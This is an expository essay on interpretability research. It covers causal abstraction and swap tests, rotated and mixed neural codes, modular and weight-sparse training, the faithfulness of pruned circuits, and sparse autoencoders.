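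### The swap test

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose using causal abstraction to define precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Here the detailed model is the network and the simple one is the algorithm. In the basic version, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons, and the sets don't overlap. A function τ maps the activity of each set to a value of its variable and ignores any neurons left over.

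The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input and every change that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

τ(network after the change) = algorithm after the translated change

Chalmers's requirement is built into this equation, because it has to hold for changes that would never happen in normal use. Researchers can't try every possible change, so they usually use activity that the network produces itself on other inputs. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and many interpretability researchers know it as activation patching. The test works like this:

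1. Propose an algorithm and guess which neurons hold one of its variables.
2. Run the network on a "source" input and record the activity of those neurons.
3. Run the network on a different "base" input, but force those neurons to take the recorded activity. Note the output.
4. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it would have for the source input.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

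The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the outputs agree. This test is more demanding than the lesion tests used to measure functional modularity, because a swap has to produce a particular new answer, whereas a lesion only has to harm the right task.

### One algorithm in two codes

The tidy and mixed codes for brightness and pitch show how the test can go wrong. The algorithm stores the brightness of a light in one variable and the pitch of a tone in another, then reports both. In the tidy network, neuron a holds the brightness and neuron b holds the pitch. In the mixed network, the same two neurons hold the scaled sum and difference:

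a = (brightness + pitch)/√2 and b = (brightness − pitch)/√2

Its output layer recovers the brightness as (a + b)/√2 and the pitch as (a − b)/√2, so the two networks produce the same output for every input.

Suppose the base input has a brightness of 1 and a pitch of 2, and the source input has a brightness of 5 and a pitch of 4. Swapping only the brightness in the algorithm gives a report of brightness 5 and pitch 2.

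| What comes from the source input | a | b | Reported brightness | Reported pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy network: neuron a | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Mixed network: neuron a | 6.36 | −0.71 | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed network: neuron b | 2.12 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed network: the direction for brightness | 4.95 | 2.12 | 5 | 2 |

In the tidy network, swapping neuron a changes the reported brightness but not the reported pitch, as the algorithm requires. In the mixed network, swapping either neuron changes both reports, and both are wrong. An experimenter who tested only single neurons would conclude that the mixed network doesn't use this algorithm.

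In the last row, the algorithm matches the network again because the experimenter rotates the activity before the swap, computing u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. (This is strictly a rotation with one axis flipped, which makes no difference here.) The base input gives u = 1 and v = 2, and the source input gives u = 5 and v = 4. The experimenter replaces the base input's u with 5, keeps v at 2, and rotates back to get the activities in the table. The network then outputs 5 and 2. It already represented both variables, in directions that combine the two neurons.

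A much smaller rotation can break the match. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that outputs "true" only if both inputs are true, and whose two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. It outputs "true" when the two activities add up to more than 1.8. If the base input is "false, true" and the source input is "true, true", swapping the first variable should give "true". But swapping the first neuron gives activities of 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Rotating the activities 20 degrees in the other direction before the swap, and back again afterwards, gives the correct answer.

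### Searching for the rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with a method called distributed alignment search. They freeze the network and use gradient descent to adjust only the rotation, so that swaps in the rotated activity produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

They tested it on small networks that received two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the pairs matched, meaning that both contained equal objects or both contained unequal ones. A natural algorithm first decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two decisions. With 16 neurons in the first layer and eight rotated dimensions for each decision, the best rotation reached an accuracy of 1.00. The best alignments with whole neurons reached between 0.60 and 0.73, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. The trained network therefore carried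 out the algorithm without giving each decision its own neurons.

The method did not find a match for every algorithm tested. Accuracy stayed near chance (0.50) for an alternative algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in one final step. It also stayed near chance on small untrained networks, but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a large random network has more accidental structure to search through.

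A variable can match a network's representation perfectly even if the network doesn't store that variable. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split that representation almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network was storing the two words, from which their relation could be worked out later. In the network that compared pairs, the same check failed to split the representation of equality, which suggests that this network did store the relation.

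### What modules add to the match

An implementation can therefore exist without modules, but modules make it shorter to describe and easier to find. If eight of a layer's 16 neurons hold one variable and the other eight hold another, the mapping is a list of which neurons belong to which variable. An arbitrary rotation of 16 neurons takes 120 angles to specify, and a rotation of the language model's 768 dimensions takes almost 295,000. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight neurons out of 16, but if the wiring already divides them into the right two groups, an experimenter has only two assignments to test.

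Knowing that some mapping works is also less informative than knowing where each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this distinction formally. A network and an algorithm can agree under every matching change without any guarantee about which part of the network represents which variable. To get that guarantee, the theory also requires each variable to have its own block of the network.

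Suppose a competitive Hebbian rule gave each neuron a single variable, and backpropagation produced a rotated version of the same code, with each variable spread across several neurons. The two networks would differ at Marr's implementation level, but that wouldn't show that either had a better algorithm, or even a different one. This weakens one possible argument for local learning, that it produces better algorithms.

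Comparing networks neuron by neuron can easily miss features they share. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) considered one network that gives each feature its own neuron and another that mixes n features equally in each neuron. They calculated that, under their assumptions, the correlation between the best-matching neurons falls to 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 features from different starting weights. The networks mixed the features differently, so their neurons matched poorly. After sparse autoencoders separated the features, the match improved sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons. It got worse for networks with eight, perhaps because those pairs had fewer features in common. A low score between a brain and an artificial network, or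 between networks trained by different rules, may therefore reflect how they mix features more than which features they represent.

Modularity could matter more for claims about machine consciousness. Chalmers developed the account of implementation to defend the claim that any system with the right computational organisation has a mind. If each component of that organisation must have its own physical region, a modular network could have a mind while a rotated version, with the same behaviour and the same steps, would not. It would be odd for the existence of a mind to depend on that difference. If independent directions of activity are enough, both networks qualify, and modules only make the organisation easier to verify. Chalmers leaves open how far the requirement for separate regions can be relaxed.

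### Mappings that do the work themselves

Networks may store some variables along curves instead of straight directions, which is a reason to allow mappings more complicated than rotations. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that Putnam's problem returns if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activity. Under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some pattern of activity that produces it.

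The mapping can then act roughly as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the network's activity, computes the value the algorithm's variable would have, and stores that value in the place set aside for the variable. After a swap, it looks up an activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network, much like the rock, contributes little except a unique label for each input.

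A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn mappings of this kind. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the model has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex mapping, the swap test gave a perfect match in untrained models of every size, with random weights. After training, the match was less accurate in the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

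Simpler mappings gave different results. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, roughly following the model's own progress on the task. The linear match therefore seems more likely to reflect what the network learned, an intuition Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. But the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too.

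Researchers can also test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues tried the learned mapping on names that weren't in its training data, it failed. This is good evidence that it had memorised something about the old names, and a reason to distrust any match that hasn't been tested this way. The mapping did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set wouldn't have exposed the problem.

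Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids the theorem, but the results can still be misleading. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features into a direction that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, a mapping more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible mapping.

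Modules would help with this problem because researchers could swap a fixed group of neurons without learning a mapping first. If the swap gives the algorithm's answer every time, a learned mapping can't have supplied the computation. The researcher could still have picked the group by trial and error, but selecting neurons can contribute far less computation than a deep network trained to make the match succeed.

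### Several explanations for one network

Even with simple mappings, a network may match more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and accepts either case.

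They searched in two ways. Starting from the network, they deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 smaller circuits that still computed the function perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. Starting from the algorithm, they tested two candidates. Both fitted, with a total of 159 ways to align them with groups of neurons, all with perfect scores on the swap test.

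Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from the network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number found by starting from the algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Looking for the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one, because many were about equally simple.

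The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since computing more functions leaves less spare capacity. A penalty on connections might have a similar effect by removing redundant routes, but they didn't test this. Even the most modular network could still have two good explanations.

These networks are far smaller than any in practical use, and it isn't certain that the problem is as severe in large ones. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They also note that the usual swap test is looser than the full theory of causal abstraction, which requires explaining the neurons that an explanation leaves out. A stricter test might eliminate many of the competing explanations. *Tracking Equivalent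 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a general fact that a network and an algorithm can be aligned in more than one way.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may accept any explanation that predicts correctly. Someone who wants to know which procedure the network actually follows needs a reason to prefer one explanation over the others, and a perfect score on the swap test doesn't provide one.

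### A chip with known modules

Clear modules don't guarantee that an experimenter will find the algorithm either. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers designed this chip, so its parts are known. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them, and a decoder turns instructions into signals that control the other parts. The simulated chip could run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

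Jonas and Kording removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. In some cases only one game stopped, so a neuroscientist who treated the games as behaviours might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

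That conclusion would be badly wrong, because no part of the chip is devoted to Donkey Kong. The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, and removing one makes a game fail if the game needs that operation in a particular way. Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable. A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of them directly helped set it.

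The chip's modules correspond to operations, but the lesions sorted its transistors by which game needed them. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip could have repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since almost any behaviour they can study uses many operations at once. Removing larger parts might show roughly what each part does, but it wouldn't explain how the parts work.

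A swap test on the chip would need a better hypothesis, such as that eight particular wires carry the number in one register. An experimenter could replace that number with another and check whether the program continues as if the register had held the new one from the start. The modules would make this easy, because the number has its own place on the chip. But the experimenter would first have to think of registers, and none of the lesions would have suggested them.

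## Whether modular networks are easier to interpret

The chip that Jonas and Kording studied had clean modules, but deleting its transistors one by one still gave a misleading picture of how it worked. So modules don't guarantee understanding, though they could save researchers a lot of work. To get parts that they can study separately, researchers can either train a network so that its parts are separable from the start, or train it in the usual way and extract separable features afterwards.

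### The case for each strategy

If a network has separable parts, researchers can experiment on them directly. They can swap the activity of a fixed group of neurons without first learning a rotation of the activations. But they have to train a new network, often a less accurate one, and an explanation of that network may not apply to the models people use.

Extracting features after training leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. It also works on existing models, nearly all of which learned by gradient descent. The forum post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that these models may be about as easy to inspect as any intelligent system we know how to build. It notes that every generally intelligent system so far consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Ordinary artificial networks are convenient to inspect because they compute in orderly steps and anyone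 can copy their weights. A network of spiking neurons has no common clock, and reading the strength of even one synapse in a physical, brain-like device could be a major project. The post adds that most of the difficulty of interpreting a model comes from the subject matter, since any model that predicts all of human writing has to represent much of the world.

The point about clocks and hardware is valid, but it applies more to spiking networks and physical devices than to local learning, because Forward-Forward and competitive Hebbian rules can run on the same matrices as backpropagation. The point about subject matter is only partly right. The tidy and mixed codes for brightness and pitch hold the same information, but the tidy one is much easier to read, so organisation matters too. Several teams have tried to measure how much it matters.

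### Circuits in networks trained for modules

Liu and colleagues judged the networks trained with their wiring penalty largely by looking at diagrams. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether the penalty also helps a program find circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that can do a particular job without the rest.

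Nainani trained five networks on handwritten digits, using different parts of the method, and looked for the neurons that detect closed loops. To find them, Nainani ran a network on a 3, which has no loop, and replaced the activity of one neuron at a time with its activity from a run on an 8. Nainani kept the neurons that moved the output closest to the output for the 8. A second search looked for neurons that detect straight lines. In the table, a smaller output gap means the circuit reproduces the full network's output better.

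| Training | Output gap, loops | Output gap, lines | Connections absent from the loop circuit | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, distance penalty and swaps | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |
| L1 and distance penalty | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.2% | 94.3 s |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96.3% | 94.8 s |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
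| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |

Most of the improvement came from the L1 penalty, which makes a network sparse without arranging it into modules. The full method did clearly better than L1 alone on loops but about the same on lines. Its circuits had roughly a third as many connections as those in the network with no penalty, which should make them easier to read, but the search was less than 2% faster. The ranges in the table come from resampling the images, not from retraining the networks, so the ranking might differ with another five networks.

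*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the wiring penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for finding the modules and working out what they do.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, rewarded separation directly. They divided the neurons into equal groups before training and added a term to the objective that favours a high value of

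C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had a C of only about 0.6 when a clustering program divided it into two groups, compared with 0.5 for a random division. With the new reward term, a small transformer (the type of network behind large language models) learned modular addition perfectly with C close to 1. The term changed how the network was organised, but the network appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer trained on the task.

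Golechha and colleagues then tested what the groups did. In a CIFAR-10 network with four groups, they ran the network with only one group switched on, and again with only that group switched off. One group could identify deer without the others, and the network failed on deer when that group was off. This is good evidence of functional modularity, at least for some categories.

They also pruned the networks to find the connections needed for each category. The circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular one. On handwritten digits, the difference averaged about 38%. But splitting a layer into four completely separate groups leaves only a quarter of its possible connections, so the modular network's circuits may be smaller partly because there were fewer connections to include. A network with the same number of connections and no groups would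 be a fairer comparison.

Golechha and colleagues also used the method when they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, further on Wikipedia text. About 1% of the correct predictions they tested needed all four groups, compared with about 30% in a version trained further without the reward. A researcher could therefore ignore part of the model when studying most predictions, which would save time but wouldn't explain what the remaining groups compute.

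### Language models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to build language models that are easier to interpret. They trained transformers on Python code by gradient descent and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections per neuron makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

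They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the model at its average activity. Among models that predicted code equally well, the sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than the ordinary models did. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task.

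The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one. Later in the model, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to where the quotation should close.

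These results partly counter the argument about subject matter, because the sparse and ordinary models learned from the same kind of text and predicted it equally well, but the sparse model had much smaller circuits. Smaller circuits aren't quite evidence for modules, though, because they can overlap. Two tasks might each need only 12 neurons but share ten of them, so damaging those ten would harm both.

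Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

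They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activity between the two models in both directions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activity, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. If this works for harder tasks, a readable model could help explain a capable one without replacing it.

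### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit can do well on a task without being the one the model uses. Suppose three neurons add 1, 4 and −4 to an output, for a total of 1. Deleting the last two leaves the output unchanged, so a pruning program would keep only the first. But the deleted neurons have large effects that cancel on this input and might not cancel on another.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found problems of this sort after repeating the work on models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the advantage was less consistent on a third. Drori then tested a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, but by pruning it Drori obtained a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and similar units)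 that did the task with more than 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned circuit.

Another test used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In the examples Drori used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.81 in those cases, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

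Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori's experiments also replaced deleted activity with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced it with averages. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful but larger circuits. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter test, the 16-fold figure is better evidence that sparse models contain small circuits that can do a task than that the models normally use those circuits.

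Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided searching for circuits and studied one weight at a time. They deleted a weight, recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured

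recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in error) / (increase in error when the weight is absent everywhere)

They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply. A good rule gives a recovery near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. For example, one weight passed almost perfectly with the rule that the current word is "import" or "from". The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed.

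| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the most useful comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. Testing on new text made the sparse model's advantage much clearer. Even so, about 85% to 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no rule that passed reliably. Some of these weights may have roles that the rules couldn't express, since the rules could describe only nearby words, not meanings or long stretches of text.

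### Extracting features from an ordinary network

The best-known tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activity h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ Dz

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is present. Training keeps the reconstruction accurate while penalising the total of z, so most entries of z are zero.

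In the earlier example of two neurons that store three features, the neurons' activities are 0.5 and 0.87 when features 1 and 2 are both present. A sparse autoencoder with the right three directions would represent these activities as z = (1, 1, 0) and recover both features, although neither has its own neuron.

The same example shows why the answer may not be unique. Suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together and the autoencoder has room for a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87). It can then reconstruct their combined activity equally well with one active unit instead of two, which halves the penalty. A researcher would find a fourth feature that the network doesn't have.

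In 2025, Leask and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find one canonical set of units. Larger autoencoders found features that smaller ones had missed, and a second autoencoder could often split the features of the first. For instance, it split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still call sparse autoencoders a standard tool, but one with systematic faults. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A general feature can also fail to activate when a more specific one covers the same input. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the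 features as one workable approximation and checking each by intervening on it.

Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to a network's weights, writing them as a sum of simpler components chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. A weight of 3 could be 2 from one component and 1 from another, so the method can separate functions even if they use the same connections. The deletion problem arises here too. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on the method reports seeing similar false circuits when pruning language models. The researcher's team now trains its decompositions against deletions chosen by an adversary, which makes it harder for errors to cancel. In the example with 1, 4 and −4, an adversary would delete only the −4, and the output would rise to 5.

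It isn't yet clear how well this works on large models. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wrote that they hope to apply their test to frontier models once researchers have found readable components in the weights of ordinary models. They also worry that a learned decomposition may reflect the objective used to find it more than the network's computation.

Both tools are hard to check because nobody knows a language model's true features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a test case by training a small model on children's stories. In each of its feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons could pass on a signal. These neurons were much easier to describe than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model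 correctly identified which passages activated it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer, giving it the correct total number of units and the correct number active at once. The similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the closest direction the autoencoder found averaged 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. Both methods only partly recovered the model's units, even though the model was small and designed to suit them.

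Single neurons in ordinary networks may also be more useful for interpretation than is often assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in the feedforward layers of language models give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and used the neurons directly to trace circuits. A sparse description can still include neurons with several roles, but the result weakens the assumption that gradient descent leaves single neurons useless for analysis.

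Connections between features can be hard to interpret even when the features themselves are clear. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread explains that features share a limited number of dimensions as they pass between layers, so a large weight can connect two features that never interact in practice. Someone reading a diagram of the connections could then infer a function that doesn't exist.

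### Why a visible module can have an unclear function

Modules have a similar problem, because we can know where a module's boundary is without knowing what happens inside it. In Golechha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the group most important for ships also helped with airplanes and birds. They suggest this is because all three have a pointed front, but all three also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, as Csordás and colleagues noticed with their airplane weights. Switching the group on and off can't distinguish these explanations, but showing the network pictures of ships on a brown background might.

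Sparsity can even make individual neurons harder to understand. Nainani warns that a wiring penalty might leave so few neurons that each has to perform several unrelated functions. The modules would then look clearly separated, although their neurons would still mix functions as much as before.

The parts of a circuit can also have other functions elsewhere in the model. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only nine of them. A second circuit, which counts how many brackets are open, uses six channels with 283 connections. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

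The explanation of that bracket circuit also predicted a new error. The model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far, so a higher average means deeper nesting. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model fail to detect that it was inside a second pair of brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This supports the explanation, and no measure of modularity could have predicted the error.

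### What local rules could add

Local rules are far from able to train large language models, which are the models people most need to interpret. Most comparisons use small images, and even on these, Tang and colleagues' version of Forward-Forward fell further behind backpropagation when the number of categories rose from ten to 100. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments at every step.

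Direct feedback alignment has performed poorly on transformers. The local learning rules that work best on images mostly imitate backpropagation, so there is little reason to expect them to produce different modules than backpropagation does.

No one appears to have published a study of the internals of a language model trained by a local rule. Tang and colleagues' single-concept neurons took their input from the activity of CLIP, which isn't such a model.

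The gap in accuracy also makes comparisons difficult, since a less accurate network may be easier to interpret just because it has learned less. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by comparing sparse and ordinary models that predicted text equally well. A test of local rules could do the same by stopping backpropagation when its network is as accurate as the locally trained one, then comparing the size and faithfulness of the two networks' circuits.

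Any benefit of brain-inspired learning might come from competition between neurons rather than from the learning rule itself. Korznikov and colleagues' model learned by gradient descent, but it let only the most active neurons pass on a signal, much like the competition in Krotov and Hopfield's Hebbian network. Engineers can therefore get some of the benefit of specialised neurons without giving up backpropagation. But the model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary model of the same ability.

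Local rules might be more practical for analysing existing models. A competitive Hebbian layer could learn a list of directions from a language model's activity, as a sparse autoencoder does, without learning language itself. Korznikov and colleagues' model would be a good test, because its neurons are known and the scores to beat are 0.47 and 0.71.

Some features of brain-like learning would make interpretation harder. Researchers use gradients to find rotations, prune circuits and train autoencoders, but these methods are difficult to apply to neurons that communicate in all-or-nothing spikes. A network that keeps learning while in use, as a brain does, would also keep changing its weights, so researchers would have to check whether earlier explanations still applied.
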